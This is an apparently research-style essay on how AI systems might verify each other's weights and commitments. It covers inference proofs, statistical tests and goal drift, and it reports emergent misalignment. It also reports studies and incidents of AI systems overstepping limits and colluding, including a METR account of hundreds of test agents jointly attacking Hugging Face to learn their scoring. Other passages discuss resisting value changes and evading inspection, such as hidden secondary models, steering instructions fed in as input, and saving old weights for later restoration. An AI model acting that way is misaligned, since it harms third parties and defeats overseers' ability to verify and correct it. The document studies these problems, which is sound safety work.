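When an inspector can't see the counterpart's inputs or activations, it can still compare answers statistically. Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024 to treat the matter as a two-sample test. The inspector asks the disclosed weights and the running system the same questions many times, and calculates whether the two collections of answers differ by more than chance. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity of answers within each collection with the average similarity between the collections. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the disclosed weights, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the running system, and $k$ scores how similar two answers are, the measure is

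$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. For a simple case, let $k$ be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If the disclosed weights answer "yes" 70% of the time, two of their answers agree 58% of the time. If the running system answers "yes" 50% of the time, two of its answers agree 50% of the time, and an answer from each system also agrees 50% of the time. The measure is 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. Identical systems would give 0, apart from chance.

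Now suppose the counterpart uses the other system for only 1% of its answers. The overall share of "yes" moves from 70% to 69.8%, and the measure falls to 0.000008. The gap between the two shares is a hundred times smaller, so the inspector needs about 10,000 times as many answers to detect it. Song cites both Gao and colleagues and a 2025 audit by Cai and colleagues for the conclusion that rare substitutions can't be detected from the visible text alone.

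A rank-based test, also described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, checks whether the running system's answers fall evenly among ranked answers from the reference model. It also needs many samples. These tests are a sensible first check because they are easy to run and require no cooperation. However, a counterpart that runs the disclosed weights until it betrays the inspector would pass all of them.

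### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained network to get an output. A proof of inference is a file that lets a checker verify that particular weights produced a particular output without repeating the whole calculation. If it also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, $A$ and $B$, the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer $C$, someone can pick a random list $r$ of 1,000 numbers and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes only 3 million multiplications. A wrong answer is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea to cover a whole network, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running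 the network.

The largest model whose inference anyone had reported proving by late 2026 was Llama 4 Maverick, an openly published model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Anthropic released FlashProve, the system that produced the proofs, in November with the post *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the system's performance. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip proves about 110 tokens per second, and an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

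Progress has been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The results in the table are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
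| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Requests of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches | Help Net Security |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion weights | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 13.9 hours | *Seal, Then Sample* |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | A random sample of the calculations | 450 seconds | Song |

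Running Llama-2-70B in a form suitable for proof took most of the 13.9 hours, and the proof took only 21 minutes. But proving 5 of 163 parts gives a 3% chance of catching someone who has altered only one part.

FlashProve is a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a real conversation, and it works only with models that use just part of their network for each word. According to Solberg, a proof by default covers only the single token most likely to follow the text. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But it isn't zero-knowledge and would eventually leak secret weights.

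FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary inference too variable to prove exactly. The whole-number version isn't quite the same model. Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next word at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. A counterpart that relied on such proofs would have to run the whole-number version, and the inspector should then study that version too.

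FlashProve-Next instead proves the ordinary calculation to within a tolerance. It checks $k$ random samples, so if a fraction $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong, the chance of catching it is $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$. Song set the default thresholds to catch providers who cheat to save money. At those settings, a provider could replace just under half the words in every response and still pass. Song also explicitly excludes small changes made after the provider has done the full computation, but between two AIs, changing "refuse" to "accept" could be enough for a betrayal.

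*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster way to check samples. The provider commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree, then reveals the activations and weights along a sampled path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof of the same 7-billion-weight model takes 388.3 seconds with an older system. The check can miss a change that lies off the sampled path.

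Proofs matter less to an inspector that already has the weights, because it can rerun the model with a small fraction of the computation a proof requires. They are more useful when the inspector has too little computing power to rerun the model, when third parties also need convincing, or when the counterpart's instructions and memories are private. Proofs could also let a counterpart show its weights once to an examiner in a closed facility, then prove to everyone else that it is using them. This would reduce the security risk of disclosure, if everyone trusts the examiner.

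The inspector can also ignore any new message that arrives without a valid proof that the disclosed weights produced it. The counterpart could still switch to other weights, but the inspector would not act on their output. This works only for messages sent to the inspector, not for what the counterpart does elsewhere.

### Other systems acting for the counterpart

A proof that one program ran does not rule out others running too. Song says that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip did it. The counterpart could run the disclosed weights on one set of machines for the inspector and have a second AI make its real plans on another. If a few dozen chips can run a trillion-weight model, the second AI could fit in a few racks in any building with enough power.

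The second, hidden AI could even steer the disclosed network through its input, by writing an instruction such as "accept whatever they offer" and passing it in as a memory or a search result. The disclosed weights would then really produce the reply, so both a rerun and a proof would confirm it. An inspector that can read the full input might notice an obvious instruction but miss a subtle one. FlashProve-Next makes this harder by committing the provider to its standing instructions in advance, but Song leaves out of scope whether what outside tools return is true.

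Someone on LessWrong suggested using up the counterpart's spare computing power so that it has none left to run undisclosed systems. If the counterpart has 100 units of computing power and its declared work takes 60, the inspector could make it use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. The inspector would have to know that the counterpart has 100 units and not 200. The counterpart might also find a faster way to solve the puzzles. While it was working on them, it would have no spare computing power to defend itself against an attack.

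*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) discusses the same gap in proposals for international AI agreements. Some would let countries run approved models but not train new ones. Rerunning samples or demanding proofs could show that the monitored chips run only approved models, but Lui notes that the countries would also need some way to account for undeclared computation.

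### What arms control offers

The United States and Russia had a similar problem with missiles. For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither side had to trust the other, because a missile is too large to leave a factory unnoticed.

Weights are far easier to hide than missiles, since anyone can copy them onto a disk. Counting chips would work better, because only a handful of factories make the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A complete record of where the chips went would limit how much undeclared computing a country or an AI could do. It would be less useful against a small hidden system, and inspectors would have to find the chips sold before the record began.

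The two countries never agreed on a chip design that both could trust for their inspections. Their caution was reasonable, because an attestation is worthless if it comes from a chip with a hidden function. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build in such a function by changing the concentration of impurities in the silicon, without adding any circuits that an ordinary optical inspection would detect.

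One draft design for monitoring data centres doesn't need a shared chip. Each side uses its own computers, and the connections between them are optical, so no electronics touch.

1. A piece of glass splits the light signal leaving the data centre, so that each side gets a copy of everything sent out.
2. The inspecting side's computer hashes the outputs. It may send home only a counter, the hashes and a signature, and the operator checks these before they leave the building.
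3. The inspecting side later names an output to audit. The operator puts the weights and the input into a sealed room, where each side reruns the calculation on its own machine.
4. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The inspector can then verify outputs without taking the weights away, and the operator doesn't have to trust the inspector's chips. The inspector still checks only a sample of outputs, so the scheme is much better at limiting the amount of cheating than at catching one decisive output. It also covers only the building where the glass is installed in the cables. Much of the engineering remains to be done, and the scheme would still have to eliminate rounding noise or allow for it.

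### If AIs controlled the hardware

Today's AIs run on machines that belong to companies. A company can replace an AI's weights without the AI knowing, so an AI that vouches for its own weights is only repeating its operator's claim. Two AIs that controlled their own data centres would not depend on a third party's honesty, but each would have more opportunity to tamper with its chips, and no company or government would be there to catch it.

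Two such AIs could build something like Tennenholtz's computer by assembling a machine on neutral ground, examining every part, loading the agreed programs together and watching the machine start. Dai's merger is an extreme version of this. If the AIs use the machine only to negotiate, either could still ignore the result.

*Trustworthy Computing* describes how a larger group of AIs could police one another with programs they have all approved. A gateway program controls access to the shared computers, and each AI has a monitor that can read its inner workings. A watcher looks for signs of AIs on computers outside the gateway's control. If it finds one, the gateway gives extra computing power to a sheriff program, which has to overpower the rogue AI and then shut itself down.

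This design addresses undisclosed systems directly, and the watcher only has to be good enough to make hiding risky. But the monitors need to understand the AIs they read, so they face every difficulty of finding goals in weights. The essay treats the sheriff as the hardest part. To defeat the rogue, the sheriff may have to improve itself until none of the other AIs can check its code. They would then have to trust it to give up its power.

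## Whether one inspection settles what an AI will do later

Even if the inspector has read the counterpart's weights correctly and has proof that they are the ones running, it still needs to know whether its findings will hold later. This question doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's one-move game, but a deployed AI acts many times, on inputs that didn't exist when it was inspected, and its weights may change between actions.

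### What a snapshot fixes

The counterpart's action at step $t$ is a function of several things:

$$a_t = f(W_t, I, h_t, T, \varepsilon_t)$$

$W_t$ is the weights at that moment, $I$ is the AI's standing instructions, and $h_t$ is its history, meaning everything it has read, written and stored in memory so far. $T$ is the set of tools it can use, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random numbers that pick among likely words. If the AI goes on learning, another function turns the old weights into new ones, using new data $d_t$:

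$$W_{t+1} = g(W_t, d_t)$$

| Term | Does disclosing the weights settle it? |
|---|---|
| Weights today | Yes |
| Weights later | Only if nobody trains the network further, or if the inspector knows the training method and all the data |
| Instructions | No, and whoever runs the AI can rewrite them |
| History | No, since most of it hasn't happened yet |
| Tools | No |
| Chance | No, but the weights and the other terms fix the odds |

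A small chance that the counterpart breaks its word matters more as a deal gets longer. If it keeps its word 99.9% of the time in some kind of situation and faces that situation 1,000 times, with each outcome independent, the chance that it breaks its word at least once is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Real models' behavior also varies a great deal from one long run to another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. The breakdowns aren't clearly linked to when the model fills its context window (the text it can take in at once).

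It is also unclear what counts as the party to a deal with an AI. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists three candidates: the weights, one running copy with its prompt, or a larger system of many copies. The draft proposes that companies keep the prompts and context from experiments that deceive a model, so that they can later make a deal with the system in the state it was in when it made its decision. If an inspector examines only the weights, a running copy or the larger system may still break the agreement.

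### Goals that drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model to pursue a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The simulation then pushed the model towards a competing goal, such as profit, with news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of the messages included an instruction to change goals.

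Drift measures how much less of its budget a model put into stocks that fit its goal when it was under pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share without pressure and $\phi_e$ the share with it, the drift is $\phi_b - \phi_e$, or 0 if that is negative. A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a drift of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift across the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

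In a harder version, the models had to first pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch back. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of an AI adopting a means as a goal in itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though after the longest runs it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already held.

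The drift seems to come from models imitating their own past behavior. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with a single message of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain the drift. When they replaced the model's past replies with gibberish, the drift rose with the number of gibberish replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

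These goals came from instructions, so an inspector would not have found them in the weights. But the weights may help predict which way an AI will drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in a row. One rule put speed first and told the agent to skip a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. By a language-model judge's count, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke this rule in none of the ten runs at the first task and in all ten by the ninth. When the rule put security first and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift.

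An inspector that knew which values training had given GPT-5 mini could have guessed the direction of this drift, though perhaps not its timing. The other two models rarely broke either rule about speed and security, but one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy in a different test. Anyone who can write a comment in the code can apply the pressure, so an outsider could push a counterpart into breaking an agreement it would otherwise have kept.

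Newer models withstand direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of the investment test. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the assigned goal, and put GPT-4o mini's record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

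AIs that pass work to one another share records like this all the time. A counterpart could be reliable when the inspector tests it with an empty memory but become unreliable after it inherits a weaker AI's notes. Its memory may also lose information when software shortens its history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* identifies this process, called context compaction, as another cause of goal drift.

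### One model and 1,200 agents

Context changed AI behaviour on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had contacted one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

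About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So nearly all of them presumably ran the same weights, but only some attacked a company.

Most of the 500 agents that did not join the attack had probably stopped running or had not yet arrived, rather than refused. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The clearest refusal that METR reports came from an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. The finer details are uncertain because METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and could not question the main model.

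Agents with the same weights behaved differently mostly because they had different histories, and agents in similar situations mostly acted alike. That is encouraging for an inspector that can recreate the right situation. But an inspector that tested a single copy on a task it could solve would probably not have seen this behavior. To see it, the inspector would have had to think of giving many copies impossible tasks and letting them talk to one another.

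### Training after the inspection

Further training can change an AI far more than its trainers expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

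The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in more than one model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, and that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family.

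An inspector that returned after such training might notice nothing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a real developer might. They then asked questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without an instruction to write the answer into a small code template. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

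| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Plain question | Question with code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The template contains nothing harmful, but it resembles the insecure examples. Such cues can be ordinary. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

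Attempts to fix the misalignment also left misbehaviour that the standard questions did not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code. Another method adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general. This also worked on the standard questions, but prompts that resembled the added instruction, including some with the opposite meaning, could bring the misbehaviour back.

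A snapshot from before the training is still somewhat useful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. An inspector that knew what training was coming and which questions to ask could use this to guess where the training might make the other AI misaligned.

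### Weights that change during use

Most current language models keep the same weights while they run, so the inspector can at least tell when someone has retrained one. This may change. In *Learning Long Context at Inference*, Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues describe a model that learns from a text as it reads. The model has 3 billion weights and can directly access only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights to predict that passage better, which lets it retain some information from text it can no longer access directly.

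Such a model changes its weights about 128 times while reading a text of 128,000 tokens. A fingerprint of the disclosed weights would be out of date after the first 1,000 tokens. However, the updates affect only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and they follow a known rule. An inspector with the starting weights and a full record of what the model read could repeat the updates and get the same weights, apart from rounding differences. It couldn't do this in advance, because the updates depend on text the model has not yet read.

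With this method, the researchers' model found a short string hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary transformer. But their model handles long texts faster, which gives developers a reason to pursue the idea.

### Changing course by reasoning

An AI might also revise its aims by thinking about them, with no new training or outside pressure. Suppose it has learned to keep its agreements with people, from examples that involved only humans. When it makes an agreement with another AI, it has to decide whether an AI counts as a person. Either answer fits its training, and the inspector may have tested it only on agreements with humans.

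The Hugging Face agents left some record of this kind of reasoning. One noted that the attack was outside its task, and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another still had a large budget for its own task and hesitated to give it up for an experiment that would help only the other agents. They encouraged it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." In another case, an agent dropped a plan to email a stranger for access to data after another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

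It isn't clear that any of these agents changed its goals. They may have been disposed to go along with their peers from the start, but only shown it once they had peers. In the equation, an AI's reasoning is part of its history, and the weights determine the probability of each next thought. An inspector could therefore give its copy a dilemma and let the copy think for any length of time. But as with a simulated betrayal, the real counterpart will meet arguments and facts that the inspector didn't think of.

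### Would a more coherent AI stay the same?

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect the goals of more advanced AIs to change less. Suppose an AI wants to keep its agreements, and someone proposes to retrain it to care only about profit. The AI predicts that it would break agreements after the retraining. That is a bad outcome according to its current goal, so it resists. If AIs become more coherent and better at protecting their goals, an old inspection should become a better guide to what they will do.

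Some evidence supports his view. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The newer models in the investment test also drifted far less than GPT-4o mini.

But an AI can resist a change only if it notices the change and has the power to resist. Today a company can retrain its model whenever it likes. A model trained on flawed code gets no warning that it will end up praising Nazis, and a model doesn't decide to drift by imitation either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, took over the fund that had strayed from its goal, it typically seemed to identify the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Omohundro's argument also assumes an AI with settled goals, and the rankings researchers have extracted from language models have so far had little effect on how well the models work.

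Mutual inspection can give an AI a reason to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart gets a payoff of 1 if the inspector rejects its goals, but could get 3 if the inspector accepted them. It might therefore serve its current goals better by retraining itself to have goals the inspector would accept. That would be a good outcome if the change lasted, but the counterpart could also save its old weights and arrange for someone to restore them after the deal.

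An AI whose goal never changes may still change its behavior, because it may have planned all along to betray its partner once it is strong enough. Menon and colleagues point out that an AI that resists goal drift could also stick to a deceptive goal for a long time, which is difficult for today's models. Resistance to drift therefore keeps a correct reading of an AI's goals useful for longer, but also makes a wrong reading more dangerous.

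### Inspecting again, or trusting for less time

The obvious remedy is to inspect repeatedly. If inspections take place every $T$ days and each has a chance $d$ of catching a harmful change, a change that happens at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of

$$T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If inspections are monthly and never miss, a change goes undetected for half a month on average. If each inspection has only a half chance of catching the change, the average is a month and a half. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this chance, $d$, could be very low for an inspector that keeps asking the same questions. A second inspection can be easier than the first because the inspector can compare the new weights with the old ones. If they are identical, it only has to examine changes to the counterpart's instructions, memory and tools.

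Repeated inspection finds a change only after it has happened, which is too late if the other AI can do its damage within an hour. An inspector can catch a change earlier by examining the update process. The two AIs could agree that neither will use new weights until the other has received the training data, repeated the training on its own copy of the model and tested the result. Reading the data would not be enough, since a model can pick up a trait from lists of numbers that look meaningless. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute for a large model. If a model learns as it reads, the two sides would have to pause after every passage or inspect only the update rule, without being able to foresee the data.

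A stricter agreement would ban all updates and require a fresh copy, with the same instructions and an empty memory, for every decision under the deal. This would fix nearly every term in the equation except the current input and chance. It would also prevent the counterpart from learning anything from the partnership, so it suits routine exchanges better than joint projects.

The easiest protection against drift is to make deals too short for it to matter. Two AIs exchanging 1,000 pieces of work can swap them one at a time, so that if one drifts, the other loses only one piece before it stops. The safe length depends on the AI. Most of the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure in the investment test, but GPT-5 mini stopped following its rule about speed within nine coding tasks.

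Some promises can't be divided this way. An AI that hands over control of its computers, or agrees to let a rival grow stronger in exchange for a share of the proceeds, takes most of its risk at the start and then has to trust the other AI for years. Yudkowsky's example is such a deal, because the checker can collect its half of the universe only long after it approves the design.

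## What a partial inspection could establish

No current method gives a full account of an AI's goals, but an inspector may not need a full account. FairBot cooperates once it has proved one fact about its opponent, and the checker in Yudkowsky's story has to verify only one commitment. An inspector could likewise check only a narrower property of the other AI, if that property is enough for the deal at hand.

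### Six properties, from easiest to hardest

| What the inspector tries to establish | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are identical to a known checkpoint | Compare hashes | Relying on a checkpoint that nobody examined properly |
| The weights descend from a known model | Align the units and see whether the weights match far better than those of unrelated models | Assuming that the descendant kept its ancestor's aims |
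| The counterpart is similar to the inspector | Compare answers or activations on the same inputs | Comparing them on inputs that have nothing to do with the deal |
| The network contains a certain mechanism | Find it, change it, and check that behaviour changes as predicted | Missing another mechanism that overrides it |
| The counterpart stays within a bound on a stated set of inputs | Test every input, or prove the bound | Leaving the decisive input out of the set |
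| The counterpart has no hidden aim | None known | Treating a failed search as proof |

The order is approximate. A crude similarity score takes less work than tracing an ancestry, and a bound over ten inputs takes only ten runs.

An inspector can check whether a network is identical to a known checkpoint without understanding it. If they match, the inspector can use anything already learned about that checkpoint, such as the findings of a competent year-long audit. Descent from a known checkpoint is much weaker evidence, because a little training can change a model's behaviour, as it did when 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The evidence from similarity depends on what the inspector compares. For example, two models could agree on 10,000 questions about geography but disagree about whether to keep a promise to a weaker partner.

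Bush and colleagues showed that the Sokoban player had a planning mechanism by changing its plans, which made it walk a different way. In a counterpart, an inspector might look for the part that recalls an agreement before the AI acts. But the AI could recall the agreement and still break it. A bound on behaviour is closer to what a deal needs, because the inspector has to know that the counterpart will keep its word in the circumstances they agreed on, but not why.

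### Why "there is one" is easier to show than "there is none"

A single input that triggers a backdoor is enough to show that a network has one. Finding that input might take years, but anyone with the weights can then confirm the result in a single run. Showing that the network has no backdoor requires accounting for every possible input, because any input left out could be the trigger.

A precise version of this problem is to determine whether any input in a given range makes a network of ReLU units break a stated rule. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. This means that a rule-breaking input is quick to check once found, but no known method can always find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time.

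For some networks, programs called verifiers can still check whether any input causes a violation. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the classic exact methods work only on small to medium-sized networks, though newer ones can handle larger networks. If a verifier finds a violation, the input that causes it is sufficient evidence, but if it finds none, a sceptic needs a proof that the search missed nothing. Such proofs tend to be large, and producing them uses a lot of memory and slows the verifier down, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

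A verifier also needs an exact rule to check. A programmer can express "never transfer more than 100 coins" as a condition on a network's outputs, but nobody knows how to do this for "has no hidden aim".

An inspector can easily show that something is absent from a network when the network's structure guarantees it, as in the handwritten Breakout player, where nothing connects to the brick inputs. A counterpart could use this by sending all its payments through a small network with a few readable rules. The inspector could check those rules completely and know which payments the small network blocks, whatever the goals of the large network behind it. The inspector would also have to know that the counterpart has no other way to pay.

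### What a guarantee costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation it takes to prove that a trained network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

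Running a network on every list gives its exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations. To find a method that needs less computation, the researchers worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates. The order of the list hardly matters. Combining this with the mathematics of attention, the researchers showed that a network must be right on a list if it is right on the simpler lists made from that list's numbers, with at most three different numbers in each. This meant they didn't need to test every list.

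Proofs that take even less compute use more of the explanation and ignore more of the network's details. To remain valid, they must treat every ignored detail as doing the most harm possible. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
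| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining errors more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |

In the second row, understanding the network cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million but weakened the guarantee. The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a proof leaves out details in ten parts of a network, each of which could shift the result by 1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. In some of the proofs Gross and colleagues tried that needed little computation, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero, although the networks were as accurate as before.

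*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of this type of proof as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a worst-case figure for its performance. The figure is valid for any network, so a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but can't make it false. In a mutual inspection, each AI could therefore supply the explanation of its own network, and the other wouldn't have to trust that explanation.

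But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the lists. In a deal between AIs, any one of those errors could be a betrayal. The inspector would need a guarantee of 100% on the inputs that matter, and a definition of betrayal as exact as "the largest of four numbers". A network with a trillion weights is also about 120 million times larger than these networks.

Later work has tried to remove the need to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with one list of features. In principle, a single procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. The proof has to follow the error from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the most that the description can be wrong at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most that the layer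 can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds, then

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l \, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful bound for individual layers of one type but none for the whole model, and they say the procedure isn't yet practical for large models. Part of the error comes from features interacting inside a unit. Penalising these interactions while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80% and increased the crosscoder's errors in reconstructing activations by only about 20%.

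Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume errors are typical. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made some progress on such estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to calculate a network's average output from its structure, without running it on examples. An inspector would need about a billion random tests to see a one-in-a-billion event, and a calculation might eventually make those tests unnecessary. So far the method applies only to simple, untrained networks, and a treacherous AI would have good reason to make its errors atypical.

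### Cooperation based on one number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that knowing a single number about each other can be enough for two players to cooperate. In one example, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, except that defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

1. Each player gives its AI a threshold.
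2. Each AI sees the difference between the two thresholds, plus a random amount of noise between 0 and 1.
3. An AI cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its own threshold, and otherwise it defects.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both AIs always cooperate and get 3. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect sometimes. The difference is now 0.1, so player 1's AI cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's cooperates 90% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from player 2's, so it gets 2.9. Neither player benefits from lowering its threshold, because doing so also makes the two AIs less similar.

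"Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium" proves that agents who see only one number, measuring how similar they are, can sustain the same outcomes as agents with full access to each other's code. For each of those outcomes, some measure of similarity makes it stable, and that measure can be as crude as "same" or "different".

Full access to code also allows deals that favor one player, as in Tennenholtz's game. In a second theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in many symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the best stable outcomes give both players equal payoffs. The theorem requires a similarity measure that treats the players alike and rates no pair as more similar than exact copies, along with a more technical condition.

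They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. In their version of the game, a network cooperates or defects by degrees, depending on how closely its output matches one of two complicated target functions. Full cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1, and full defection gives −5. Each network received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed on average. Networks that started from random weights and took turns improving against each other generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and a random opponent. The two networks then trained against each other and settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks could therefore learn to cooperate, but they needed the initial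 training to do so, and they lost some cooperation as they trained against each other.

The theory assumes that both AIs receive a truthfully reported similarity score, perhaps from a mediator. The score also has to change when one of them becomes more inclined to defect. A score based on general knowledge wouldn't, since an AI could plan a betrayal without changing its answers about geography.

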